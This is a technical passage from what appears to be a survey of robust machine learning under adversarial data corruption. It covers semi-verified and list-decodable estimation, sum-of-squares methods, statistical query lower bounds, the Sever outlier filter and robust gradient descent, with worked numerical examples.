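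If no verified point is available, the learner can try random untrusted points. On the order of log(1/p)/α candidates are enough to keep the failure probability at p. At α = 0.1, about 90 candidates will include one within twice the guaranteed error with 99 per cent probability. The adversary has seen these points, but S limits how much of their noise lines up with the ellipse on average, so the adversary cannot stretch the ellipse towards the noise of most of them.

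### A large survey and a few true answers

Verified data can also consist of correct answers to some of the questions. Meister and Valiant's *A Data Prism*, discussed in the section on crowdsourcing, gives market research as an example. A company has surveyed many customers, each of whom gave a yes-or-no opinion on j products from a large range. It later wants to know what students think, but the survey did not record who was a student. If students make up more than a 2^(−j) fraction of the customers and all agree with one another, the company can hire a few students to judge some random products and work out their opinions on the rest from the survey. Similarly, researchers could use a medical database to learn about people with a particular genetic mutation if they can study a few known carriers.

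The number of verified answers needed does not depend on the number of products, but it grows quickly with j. To get all but a fraction η of the products right, the paper's linear-time algorithm needs about 4^j/η verified answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At η = 0.05, that is about 320 for j = 2 and 21 million for j = 10.

A slower method needs far fewer verified answers, and it also picks from a list. As before, the survey rules out at least one of the 2^j possible answer patterns for every set of j products. A theorem of David Haussler then gives a list of at most e(j + 1)(2e/η)^j complete answer sheets such that every sheet consistent with the survey differs from one on the list in at most a share η of the products. For j = 10 and η = 0.025, the list may have 7 × 10²⁴ entries, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 57. The learner returns the sheet that agrees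 best with the verified answers. This takes on the order of (j·log(1/η) + log(1/p))/η verified answers, or about 700 at j = 10, η = 0.05 and p = 0.01, again ignoring constants. But the running time seems to grow at least as fast as the number of products raised to the power j. Meister and Valiant leave open whether a fast algorithm can work with this little verified data.

In one of their examples, the survey shows that any two products have the same answer. The answers are then either all yes or all no, and one verified answer decides between them. In another example, the survey shows only that no two products both have the answer no. At most one product then has the answer no, and it could be any of them. If there is one among 10,000 products, checking 100 at random has only a 1% chance of finding it, so the learner has to accept a small share of errors.

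Methods based on low-rank matrices, such as the nuclear-norm program for crowdsourcing, probably cannot handle such a small α. If each row of a table has only j entries, some matrix of rank j fits every entry exactly. Such a matrix can describe only about j groups of customers, but here the students may be one of nearly 2^j groups.

Zeng and Shen's crowd-trained classifier, described earlier, saves verified data in another way, by letting the learner choose which items to verify.

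### Sources of different quality

Real datasets often fall between fully verified and fully untrusted. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) gives each data point i its own probability ε_i of being corrupted, and assumes the learner knows these probabilities at least roughly. In the semi-verified model, ε_i is zero for a few points and close to 1 for the rest.

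For distributions inside a ball of radius r, they find the best possible expected squared error for the mean, up to a constant factor:

r² · min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of points with ε_i at most t. To achieve it, the learner can average all the points below the best threshold t and discard the others. Suppose that there are 100 verified points, 10,000 points with a corruption rate of 5 per cent, and a million with a rate of 50 per cent. Using only the verified points gives an error of 0.01r². Adding the 10,000 reduces it to 0.0026r², but adding the million as well raises it to about 0.25r². Chaudhuri and colleagues also give a smoother version, in which a point's weight decreases linearly with its corruption rate until it reaches zero. In preliminary tests on synthetic data, it sometimes did better than a sharp threshold.

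With 100 verified points and a million others that are 90 per cent corrupted, according to the formula it is better to ignore the million. This is consistent with the earlier results because the formula describes the worst distribution in the ball. The proof uses a distribution whose points all lie at the two ends of a single line. In the earlier examples, the untrusted data helped because the noise was spread over many directions.

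For Gaussian data with identity covariance, the answer is less complete. Let F be the minimum over t of d/N(t) + t². When F is below a small constant, the best squared error is at least of order F/√d and at most of order F. In 10,000 dimensions, these bounds differ by a factor of 100. Linear regression with Gaussian features has the same gap. If 90 per cent of the untrusted data are corrupt, F is small only when the verified points far outnumber the dimensions. With k verified points, the best squared error is then somewhere between √d/k and d/k, and averaging the verified points alone achieves d/k. The result therefore doesn't show whether the untrusted data can improve on that average, and it doesn't cover the case of only a few verified points. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chaudhuri and colleagues pose the optimal rates for semi-verified learning as an open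 question.

### When the verified or untrusted data are not as assumed

All the semi-verified guarantees assume that at least a share α of the untrusted data comes from p*. If the market survey included no students, for example, the hired students would only select the least bad of several wrong answers. When estimating a mean, the learner can check for this problem using two further verified points x and x′. If c is the chosen candidate, the inner product ⟨x − c, x′ − c⟩ is on average the squared distance from c to the true mean. In 10,000 dimensions with σ = 1, a candidate at distance 45 gives an inner product of about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 120, so the check would detect a candidate much further away than the guarantee allows.

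The verified points must also come from p*, and the learner cannot check this with the untrusted data. If a supposedly verified point comes from another group, the learner will choose that group's answer. The hired students may have different tastes from those who took the survey years earlier. A learner with several verified points can guard against occasional mistakes by settling each comparison by a majority vote of the points. With the coarse list of 19 candidates, the learner would still choose correctly if two of five points were false.

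## Gaussian means and linear regression when most data are corrupted

In the 2017 paper by Charikar and colleagues, the error of the list of estimates for a Gaussian mean grows like 1/√α, although √log(1/α) is possible with unlimited computation. The paper's theorem on short lists does not apply to linear regression. Later methods do better on both problems, but their running time is d to a power that grows as α shrinks.

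### What the variance misses

Suppose that α = 0.01 and the good points have standard deviation 1 in every direction. The adversary picks a direction v and centres the bad points 10 away from the good mean along v. The bad points all have the same coordinate along v and look like a standard Gaussian in every other direction. Along v, the variance of the whole dataset is then

0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 0.99 · 10² = 1,

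exactly what clean data would show. The mean of the dataset is 9.9 away from the good mean, but a method that looks only at means and variances finds nothing wrong.

A learner can detect the attack from the fourth moment, because the average fourth power of the distance from the overall mean along v is about 102, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian. In general, a share α of the points at distance D adds about αD^(2t) to the 2t-th moment. This addition is hard to detect only if D is at most of order α^(−1/(2t)). A learner who can check all moments up to the 2t-th should therefore achieve an error of that order, which is also the best possible rate for data with bounded 2t-th moments.

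### Filters that return several datasets

Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm based on this idea in the 2017 paper where they determined the best possible errors. It computes the mean of all the points, then looks for a polynomial of degree at most t whose values vary far more over the data than they would over a standard Gaussian centred at that mean. The search is an eigenvalue computation on a matrix with about d^t rows. If no such polynomial exists, the computed mean is within order α^(−1/(2t)) of the good mean, up to logarithmic factors. If one exists, many points must lie far from the others, and the polynomial's values help separate them.

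A learner can discard the points far from the median when the bad points are a minority, but when they are a majority, the median may itself be bad. The algorithm therefore uses a multifilter, which returns several subsets of the data, at least one of them substantially cleaner than the original. The subsets may overlap, so a cut doesn't have to split the good points between them. The algorithm then treats each subset as a new dataset.

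Repeated splitting could produce a huge number of subsets. One way to prevent this is to require that the squared sizes of the new subsets add up to at most the squared size of the old one. The sum of squared sizes over all subsets then never exceeds n². If every final subset must have at least αn/2 points, there are at most 4/α² of them, and merging nearby candidate means shortens the list further.

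Polynomials of degree two or more cause a further difficulty because their variance under a Gaussian can depend on the mean, unlike that of a linear function. For example, x² has variance 2 + 4μ² when x has mean μ and variance 1. A large variance may therefore come from outliers or from a wrong guess of μ. To tell these apart, Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the polynomial with related ones that take several data points as inputs and are linear in each. They plug in random data points one at a time. If the size of the polynomial jumps at some step, the values of a linear function are too spread out, which yields a multifilter. If it never jumps, the good points have a small variance, so the learner can use the original polynomial to separate the outliers.

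The table shows how the error factor α^(−1/(2t)) falls with the degree, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on t:

| Degree t | Factor at α = 0.01 | Factor at α = 0.0001 | Matrix rows for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1 million |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 100 million |

Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may be practical for small t because it doesn't need semidefinite programming. For large t, the ignored constants matter. With t of order log(1/α), the guaranteed error is of order log(1/α)^1.5. At α = 0.01, log(1/α)^1.5 is 9.9, about the same as 1/√α, which is 10. At α = 0.000001, it is 51, while 1/√α is 1,000. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* cites a 2022 algorithm that reaches the optimal order √log(1/α) using d^(O(log(1/α))) samples, where O(·) hides a constant factor.

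More accurate mean estimates also improve clustering. For k equally common Gaussians with identity covariance, the polynomial method works when the means are about k^c apart, for any fixed c > 0. The best earlier efficient method, published by Vempala and Wang in 2002, needed a separation of about k^(1/4). If the components have different unknown standard deviations, the learner can estimate them from the distances between points. Two points from the same Gaussian with standard deviation σ are about σ√(2d) apart, so the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour usually determines σ to within a constant factor.

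If the learner knows only that the variance is bounded, the factor 1/√α is already optimal, so research on this case has concentrated on speed. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives an algorithm that returns order 1/α candidates in roughly the time needed for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the data's leading directions of variation. The almost-linear-time method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, described earlier, avoids PCA altogether.

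### Evidence that accuracy has to cost time

Statistical query algorithms, mentioned in the section on offsets, offer a way to study whether the power d^t is necessary. Such an algorithm chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the data distribution to within a tolerance τ. Estimating an average this accurately from samples takes about 1/τ² of them, so if an algorithm needs a very small τ, that suggests it would need many samples. The model covers gradient descent, spectral methods and most methods based on moments.

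The hard datasets resemble the attack above. Each has a direction v such that the data are exactly Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to v. Along v, a fraction α of the data comes from a shifted Gaussian, and the adversary arranges the rest so that the first several moments of the combined data match those of a standard Gaussian. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices of v, and a query with moderate tolerance can distinguish only a few of the corresponding datasets from pure Gaussian noise.

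Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a statistical query algorithm with error of order α^(−1/t) needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about d^(−Ω(t)), up to a factor that depends only on α and t. Here Ω(t) means at least a constant times t. Among statistical query algorithms, the exponent in their algorithm's running time is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. The lower bound is strong evidence of hardness but not a proof, because some efficient algorithms fall outside this class. Gaussian elimination, for example, can find a hidden parity rule from noiseless examples, which no efficient statistical query algorithm can do.

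### A ladder of semidefinite programs

The polynomial filter relies on the exact moments of a Gaussian. Sum-of-squares relaxations can also use upper bounds on the moments, so they work for a wider range of distributions. They form a hierarchy of semidefinite programs, in which a higher degree gives a tighter relaxation but a larger program.

As a small example of the hierarchy, let a, b and c each be +1 or −1. The sum ab + bc + ca is always 3 or −1, so its average under any probability distribution is at least −1. The degree-2 relaxation replaces the distribution with a table of claimed averages for the pairwise products, and requires only that the average of every squared linear function is non-negative. A table that assigns −½ to all three products passes this test, but no real distribution has these averages, because they sum to −1.5.

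At degree 4, squares of quadratic functions must also have non-negative averages. Since a² = b² = c² = 1,

(1 + ab + bc + ca)² = 4(1 + ab + bc + ca),

so the total can no longer be below −1. A table that passes all the tests up to degree t is called a pseudo-distribution. Any inequality with a proof of this kind, which writes the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares of low degree, holds for every pseudo-distribution of sufficient degree. With N unknowns, finding a pseudo-distribution takes time N^(O(t)).

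In mean estimation, the unknowns are the mean and one variable per data point, equal to 1 if the point is in the good set and 0 otherwise. The earlier relaxation of the stable-set search, which replaced the products c_i c_j with a matrix, is an example of the lowest level of the sum-of-squares hierarchy. Higher levels can use bounds on higher moments, provided those bounds have sum-of-squares proofs.

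Raghavendra and Yau (2019), in *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*, obtained a list of length polynomial in 1/α in this way, with a guarantee similar to an earlier one by Kothari and Steinhardt. If such a proof shows that the good points have 2t-th moments of at most σ^(2t), the error is of order σ·α^(−1/t), and the running time is d to a power polynomial in 1/α. This error improves on 1/√α only when the bound holds for moments above the fourth. The best possible exponent of α is −1/(2t).

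When several means are plausible, the pseudo-distribution can be a mixture of them, and its average may not be close to any of them. Raghavendra and Yau separate the means by conditioning. They choose a data point at random, assume that it is good, and update the pseudo-distribution accordingly. After conditioning on a few well-chosen points, the pseudo-distribution concentrates around one mean. Repeating the process with other random choices produces the list.

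### Buying accuracy with a longer list

Since no list of length polynomial in 1/α can improve on the order √log(1/α), *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) asks how much longer the list must be for a smaller error η. For Gaussian data with identity covariance, the answer is

exp(C·log²(1/α)/η²)

candidates, in any dimension. A list of this length is sufficient for one value of the constant C and necessary for a smaller one. Halving the error raises the length of the list to the fourth power. With C = 1 and α = ¼, the formula gives about 165,000 candidates for η = 0.4 and 3 × 10⁸³ for η = 0.1.

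Earlier proofs could not achieve a small η because they relied on finding a set that shares about α²n points with the good set, and those points may not be representative of the good data. For example, if they are the top tenth of a Gaussian sample in some direction, their mean is 1.75σ from the true mean.

The new proof counts the plausible means directly. A mean μ_i is plausible if α times the density of N(μ_i, I) never exceeds the density of the data. Take a list of plausible means that are at least η apart, and let q_i be the probability that a draw from N(μ_i, I) lands nearer to μ_i than to any other mean on the list. The regions nearest to each mean do not overlap, so the q_i sum to at most 1/α. If the means are far apart, each q_i is at least ½, so the list has at most 2/α members. But each q_i may be tiny when the means are close together, and the proof then needs a better lower bound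 on the sum.

Let p_i be the probability that a standard Gaussian vector has a larger inner product with μ_i than with any other mean on the list, so the p_i add up to 1. The region that defines q_i, shifted to the origin, contains the region that defines p_i plus a margin of η/2 all around it. Such a margin greatly increases a small Gaussian probability. For example, a half-space with probability one in a million starts 4.75σ from the centre, and extending it by 0.5σ makes it more than ten times as likely. In general, q_i is larger than p_i by a factor of about exp(cη√log(1/p_i)), for some constant c.

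If all L means have p_i = 1/L, the q_i add up to at least exp(cη√log L). This sum cannot exceed 1/α, so log L is at most log²(1/α)/(c²η²), which gives the formula. When the p_i are unequal, the proof uses a theorem of Sudakov on the maxima of Gaussian variables to show that the p_i cannot be too concentrated on a few means.

The matching algorithm, which does not use sum-of-squares, starts from the less accurate list of the 2022 algorithm and filters the data with high-degree polynomials. It then finds a subspace that nearly contains the true mean and whose dimension does not depend on d. It searches a fine grid within that subspace. For each grid point, a convex program tests whether some weighted set of αn data points around it has nearly Gaussian moments.

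For fixed α and η, the running time is polynomial in d. With L for the length of the list, it is

d^(O(log L)) + exp(exp(Õ(log L))),

where Õ also hides logarithmic factors. For α = ¼ and η = 0.4, setting the constants to 1 and ignoring the logarithms gives d¹² plus a number with more than 70,000 digits. The result shows what is possible in principle, but nobody could run this algorithm at such accuracies.

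Choosing from the list takes on the order of log L/η² verified points, while averaging verified points alone takes on the order of d/η². At α = ¼, η = 0.1 and d = 10,000, again with constants set to 1, choosing from the list takes about 19,000 verified points and averaging takes about one million.

### Regression losses without curvature

Theorem 2.3 of Charikar and colleagues requires every good loss to be strongly convex, but the squared loss of a single data point is not. A fitted vector ŵ_i can move in d − 1 directions without changing this loss, so it can have a low loss and still be far from w*. Averaging d or more points into one loss would restore curvature in those directions. But if the learner groups the points at random, only about a fraction α^d of the groups will have no bad points.

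For some feature distributions, no method can produce a short list. Suppose each data point has d random signs as features and an independent random sign as its response. For every coordinate j, half of the points satisfy y = x_j. So when α = ½, the good points could follow the rule w* = e_j, the unit vector along axis j, for any j. Any two of these d vectors are √2 apart, so a list needs at least d members to contain an estimate within 0.7 of each. The other points satisfy y = −x_j, so this limit holds even when the data are a clean mixture of two linear rules.

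The problem is that half of the possible feature vectors lie on the hyperplane x_j = x_k, where the rules e_j and e_k make the same predictions. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019), in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, showed that a short list exists if every hyperplane through the origin contains less than a share α of the good features, at least when the good responses have no noise. They also proved that if this condition fails even slightly, some distributions require a list of at least d answers. Gaussian features satisfy the condition because, with probability 1, any given hyperplane contains none of them. For features made of random bits, Karmalkar and colleagues still gave an algorithm, under the extra assumption that all coordinates of w* have the same magnitude.

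The adversary can create exponentially many rules that each fit αn points exactly, so listing every such rule is not enough. Suppose the data split into disjoint sets of at least αn points, each with a rule that fits it exactly. There are at most 1/α sets, so one of them contains at least a share α of the good points. The rule w for that set agrees with w* on those good points, so their features x all satisfy ⟨x, w − w*⟩ = 0. If w differed from w*, a share α of the good features would lie on one hyperplane. The condition rules this out, so w = w*.

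Most datasets do not split so neatly. Karmalkar and colleagues therefore allow overlapping sets and look for a probability distribution over them that spreads weight over the data points as evenly as possible. The good points then receive at least a share α of the total weight, because if they received less, mixing in the good set would make the weights more even. Drawing on the order of 1/α sets from this distribution very probably yields one whose rule is w*.

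Noise limits the accuracy. Two rules at distance D make predictions within σ of each other on about a 0.8σ/D share of Gaussian features. The rules become hard to tell apart when that share reaches α, at D ≈ 0.8σ/α, or 8σ for α = 0.1. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, confirmed that the best possible error is of order σ/α, up to a factor of √log(1/α) either way. Corruption thus limits accuracy much more in regression than in estimating a Gaussian mean. With unlimited computation, order d/α³ samples and a list of order 1/α rules are enough to reach this error.

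### One vote per data point

To make the search efficient, Karmalkar and colleagues write its conditions as polynomial equations. Let b_i be 1 if point i belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. For noiseless data, the conditions are

- b_i² = b_i for every i, and Σ b_i = αn;
- b_i(y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩) = 0 for every i;
- ‖w‖² ≤ 1.

The algorithm finds the pseudo-distribution that satisfies these conditions and uses the data points most evenly. It cannot draw sets from a pseudo-distribution, which is only a table of averages. So it computes a vote for each data point:

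v_i = (average of b_i w)/(average of b_i).

For a real distribution, this would be the average rule among the sets that contain point i. As in the 2017 semidefinite program, each data point gets its own parameter vector. The algorithm draws points at random, with probability proportional to their average b_i, and adds their votes to the list. Each draw is a good point with probability at least α, and a good point's vote is accurate at least half of the time. At α = 0.1, 90 draws will therefore include at least one accurate vote with probability 99 per cent.

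The proof that good points vote accurately has to use polynomials to express the condition that a point lies near the hyperplane. This is a yes-or-no condition, so Karmalkar and colleagues approximate it by a polynomial that equals 1 on the hyperplane and has a small average square over the good features. Polynomials grow quickly far from zero, so the features also need light tails, which Gaussian features have. Even for Gaussian features, describing a thin slab around the hyperplane takes a polynomial of high degree. For an error of η, the slab's width is of order α²η², and the degree is of order 1/(α⁴η⁴), up to logarithms.

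Raghavendra and Yau independently solved the same problem with their conditioning method. Diakonikolas and colleagues compare the two algorithms for Gaussian features, ‖w*‖ ≤ 1 and an error of ¼:

| Method | Samples | Running time | List length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmalkar and colleagues | (d/α)^(O(1/α⁴)) | (d/α)^(O(1/α⁸)) | order 1/α |
| Raghavendra and Yau | d^(O(1/α⁴)) | d^(O(1/α⁸)) · (1/α)^(log(1/α)) | (1/α)^(O(log(1/α))) |

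The first algorithm tolerates noise up to order α, and the second only up to order α^1.5. Both run in polynomial time for a fixed α, but neither is practical because the exponent contains 1/α⁴, which is already 10,000 at α = 0.1.

According to *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022), an error-reduction technique from 2021 weakened the dependence on the target error η by replacing the factor 1/η⁴ in the exponent with log(1/η). The 2022 paper's method removes the dependence and recovers w* exactly, provided the good responses are noiseless. It needs no bound on the length of w* and works for Gaussian features with any unknown covariance. Its list is larger, with 1/α raised to a power polynomial in 1/α, but the list size still doesn't depend on the dimension.

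### Why the exponent has to grow

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms cannot avoid an exponent that grows with 1/α when the features are Gaussian, the noise is σ ≤ α and the target error is ¼. Such an algorithm must make exponentially many queries, return an exponentially long list, or use a tolerance so small that simulating a query takes at least σ·d^(Ω(1/√α)) samples.

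Their adversary works on each value of the response separately. Among good points with response y, the features are standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to w* and follow a narrow Gaussian with mean proportional to y along w*. The adversary adds bad points with the same response so that the combined features match many moments of a standard Gaussian along w*. Finding the direction of w* then requires queries that can detect differences in very high-order moments.

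This becomes harder as |y| grows, because the narrow Gaussian moves further from the centre and disguising it takes more bad points. But few good points have very large responses, so the adversary can surround them with many bad points and use slightly fewer elsewhere, keeping the bad points to at most a 1 − α fraction of the data.

The lower bound is far below the running times of the known algorithms. At α = 0.01, 1/√α is 10, while the 1/α⁴ in those algorithms is 100 million. The bound rules out a fixed exponent for this class of algorithms, but methods much faster than the two from 2019 may still exist.

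The bound also separates regression with arbitrary bad data from regression on a clean mixture. When the data are a mixture of k linear rules with equal weights, Gaussian features and well-separated parameters, a 2020 algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite needs a number of samples and a running time that are only quasi-polynomial in k, that is, k to a power polynomial in log k. As with the mixtures in the clustering section, a learner could instead run a list-decoding algorithm with α = 1/k, but the lower bound implies that no statistical query algorithm using this method can match the 2020 result.

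## Removing outliers by their gradients, in theory and on real data

The methods of the previous section tolerate a corrupted majority, but their running time grows steeply as α shrinks. When only a small fraction ε of the losses is corrupted, ordinary training plus one extra matrix computation can be enough, as in Sever, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues. Sever fits one parameter shared by all the losses, deletes the data points whose gradients stand out, and fits again.

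### Fit, filter and refit

Sever repeats five steps:

1. Fit a parameter w to the remaining points with any standard learner.
2. Compute each point's gradient ∇f_i(w) and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most. It is the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows.
4. Give each point a score τ_i, the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
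5. If the average score is small enough, return w. Otherwise draw a threshold at random between 0 and the highest score, delete every point whose score reaches it, and go back to step 1.

The filter deletes point i with probability τ_i/τ_max. The consensus test of the 2017 semidefinite program lowered weights in the same proportion, but deterministically.

The five-point example from the section on offsets, with four good points on the line y = 2x and a bad one at x = 100, shows why gradients reveal more than residuals. Least squares misses the bad point by only 0.6 and the good points by between 2 and 8, so deleting the points with the largest losses would remove good ones first. The gradient of ½(y − wx)² is −x(y − wx), which is the residual multiplied by −x, so the good points have gradients of about −2, −8, −18 and −32, and the bad one has a gradient of about +60. The bad point therefore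 has the highest score, and the filter always deletes it. The filter also deletes the good point at x = 4 with probability 28 per cent, but the next fit gives the correct slope either way.

The bad gradients have to be large because the gradients at an unconstrained minimum w sum to zero. If w fits the good data poorly, the good gradients have a non-zero average, which the bad ones must cancel. When a fraction ε of the points is bad, their average gradient must be (1 − ε)/ε times as long as the good average, or 99 times as long at ε = 0.01.

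Like the fake points in the first section, such gradients need not be unusually long in high dimensions. If the good gradients in 10,000 dimensions have a mean of length 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, their typical length is about 100, so a bad gradient of length 99 looks ordinary. But the variance of the whole dataset is about 100 along the direction that the bad gradients share, compared with about 1 in any perpendicular direction, so they can be found using the top singular vector.

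### What the filter guarantees

The learner supplies σ, an upper bound on the gradient spread S. In the proof, the filter deletes points only while the average score exceeds 12σ². The next step is to show that the filter deletes, on average, at least as many bad points as good ones. Since deletion probabilities are proportional to scores, this holds if the bad points have at least half of the total score.

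The good points' average score is at most 2σ² plus the squared distance, along v, between their average gradient and the overall average gradient. If this squared distance is at most 4σ², the good points' average score is at most 6σ². That is no more than half the overall average score, so the good points account for at most half of the total score. If the squared distance exceeds 4σ² and good points outnumber bad ones by at least two to one, the bad points' average gradient must lie even further from the overall average to balance the good points, and the bad points have the larger total score.

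On average, the number of good points already deleted plus the number of bad points still present never rises. This total starts at no more than εn, so with probability at least 9/10 it never exceeds 10εn. At ε = 0.01, the good points deleted by the filter therefore make up at most a tenth of the data. The proof requires two-thirds of the dataset to remain after up to 11εn deletions, so as written it covers ε only up to about 3 per cent.

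When the filter stops, the remaining gradients have a variance of order σ² at most in every direction. A share ε of bad points at distance D from the rest adds about εD² to the variance, so D can be at most of order σ/√ε, and the bad points can shift the average gradient by at most εD, or order σ√ε. The returned w is therefore close to a critical point of the population loss: no permitted direction lets f̄ fall faster than order σ√ε, apart from the base learner's own optimisation error. Diakonikolas and colleagues derive two bounds from this:

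- if f̄ is convex, the excess loss is at most of order σ√ε·r;
- if f̄ is strongly convex at rate κ, the excess loss is at most of order σ²ε/κ, and w lies within order σ√ε/κ of w*.

The second bound requires only the average f̄ to have curvature. Theorem 2.3 of the 2017 paper required every good loss to have it, which ruled out linear regression. In regression, the gradients vary more when w is far from w*, so the learner runs Sever repeatedly in shrinking balls. If the noise has variance 1 and the features have bounded fourth moments and vary enough in every direction, the final distance to w* is of order √ε.

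The guarantee for classification is weaker. With the logistic loss, or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩) of a support vector machine, the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The best w may be very long, so the learner searches only a ball of radius ε^(−1/4). If few data points lie near any hyperplane, this restriction adds order ε^(1/4) to the loss. The error due to corruption is of order √ε times the radius, which is also ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/4) is 0.32, while w = 0 has a hinge loss of 1, so the bound is informative only if the hidden constant is small. The bound does tend to zero with ε, unlike the 2017 bound for logistic regression.

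Diakonikolas and colleagues object that the 2017 program requires solving a large semidefinite program and loses a lot of accuracy compared with standard training even when there are no outliers. The calculations in earlier sections support both objections. Estimating a mean in 10,000 dimensions involved more than a billion unknowns, and on clean data the penalty pulled the estimate 5.4σ away from the mean. If Sever deletes nothing, it returns the ordinary fit. But Sever cannot replace the program when α is ½ or less, because its filter treats the smaller group as the bad one and may delete the good points when most of the points are corrupted.

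### A robust gradient at every step

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, built the protection into gradient descent itself. The gradient of f̄ at any w is the mean of the good losses' gradients, so estimating it from corrupted data is a robust mean estimation problem. Each step uses such an estimate g_t:

w_{t+1} = P(w_t − η·g_t),

where η is the step size and P moves a point outside H to the nearest point inside. The Huber loss from the regression section achieves robustness by changing the objective. Prasad and colleagues keep the objective and change the way the learner follows its slope.

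Small errors in g_t do not accumulate. Suppose that f̄ is strongly convex and smooth (its gradient changes at a limited rate), that η is small enough, and that each estimate is within a of the true gradient. Then

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ηκ)·‖w_t − w*‖ + ηa.

Each step shrinks the previous error by a fixed factor and adds at most ηa, so the error settles at no more than a/κ. With a of order σ√ε, this bound matches Sever's guarantee. For logistic regression, Prasad and colleagues have to keep w in a bounded set, because the curvature vanishes as w grows. Their method also handles clean data with heavy tails. It beat several competing methods in their experiments on synthetic and real data.

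*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) bounds the excess loss without fixing an algorithm, for distributions where deleting a small share of the data changes the average gradient only slightly at every parameter. The bound is not necessarily optimal.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also describe a version of robust gradient descent, but prefer Sever in practice. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train large models, uses only one or a few points per step, while a robust estimate needs the whole dataset at every step. Sever usually needs only a few complete fits, and each can use software written for that problem. They also found that when the algorithm keeps track of which points it has deleted, few runs of the filter delete anything, so filtering at every step is wasteful.

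However, robust gradient descent has a theoretical advantage. Sever's proof requires a single set of good points whose gradients behave well at every w, whereas robust gradient descent allows a different set for each w, so the set can change between steps.

### The smallest possible excess loss

In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy, Zhou and Wright use this weaker requirement to find the best possible guarantee for small ε. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm has an excess loss of at most

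D·(σ√ε + σ√(d/n)),

where D is the diameter of H, at most 2r. The first term is the price of corruption, and the second is the statistical error that would remain on clean data. Once n reaches about d/ε, the second term is no larger than the first. In 10,000 dimensions with ε = 0.01, that is about a million points.

They also prove a matching lower bound. For some distributions, every algorithm has an excess loss of at least this order with probability at least ½, even if all the losses are convex and smooth.

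A one-dimensional example shows where the term σ√ε comes from. One distribution has probability ε at σ/√ε and the rest at zero, and a second has probability ε at −σ/√ε and the rest at zero. Both have variance at most σ². An adversary who replaces the nonzero points with zeros makes samples from the two distributions identical, apart from chance variation in how many nonzero points there are. With the loss −wx and w between −D/2 and D/2, the best parameter is D/2 for the first distribution and −D/2 for the second. Any choice of w therefore has an excess loss of at least Dσ√ε/2 for one of them.

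Sever has the same corruption term, but its proof needs more data. The number depends on L, the greatest distance between the gradient of any single loss and that of f̄. Diakonikolas and colleagues put the requirement at about dL²/(εσ²) points. Gao and colleagues argue that the proof misapplies a concentration inequality, and that the correct number is

dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴.

The added term may be unnecessary. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the squared deviations. A multiplicative Chernoff bound also uses their small average, and appears to give the original number. Both formulas require a lot of data. If the deviations have length about σ√d, then L²/σ² is about d, and the example with 10,000 dimensions needs 10¹⁰ points by the first formula and 10¹² by the second. For untruncated Gaussian data, L is infinite because a point can lie arbitrarily far from the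 mean.

To avoid depending on L, Gao and colleagues run robust gradient descent on a grid. At each step the learner rounds w to the nearest grid point and estimates the gradient there. If f̄ is smooth and the grid is fine enough, rounding changes the gradient by at most about σ√ε. The individual losses need not be smooth. The proof then needs the good points to be well behaved only at the finitely many grid points. The learner doesn't need to store the grid, which would be far too large, because it can round d coordinates in about d operations. If σ is unknown, the learner can estimate a suitable grid spacing from the data.

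### Shifted test data and online learning

All these guarantees assume that the learner will use its parameter on data from p*. Distributionally robust optimisation instead allows for a shift in that distribution, by minimising the worst expected loss over all distributions within distance ρ of p*. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, studied this problem when the training set is also corrupted. They measured distance by the Wasserstein-1 metric, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

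Some earlier formulations treated the training outliers as another distribution shift. Li and colleagues object that the guarantees for these formulations can get worse with the dimension and may not reduce to ordinary robust learning when ρ is zero. They treat the outliers and the shift separately. For convex losses that depend on the prediction ⟨w, x⟩, with slope at most ζ in that prediction, the worst case over nearby distributions equals the ordinary expected loss plus a penalty on the size of w. They then use a robust mean estimate to handle the outliers. With about d/ε samples, the error is of order ‖w*‖σζ√ε, where σ² bounds the variance of the features.

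Corruption can also arrive one step at a time. In online learning, the learner picks a parameter in each of T rounds, suffers a loss and sees a gradient. Its regret is its total loss minus that of a fixed parameter u. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, let an adversary falsify the gradient in about k rounds and place no limit on the size of the parameters. If no true gradient is longer than a known G, their regret is at most of order

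‖u‖·G·(√T + k),

up to logarithms, and they prove a matching lower bound. Without corruption the best possible regret is already of order ‖u‖G√T, so in 10,000 rounds the learner can tolerate about 100 false gradients without a worse rate.

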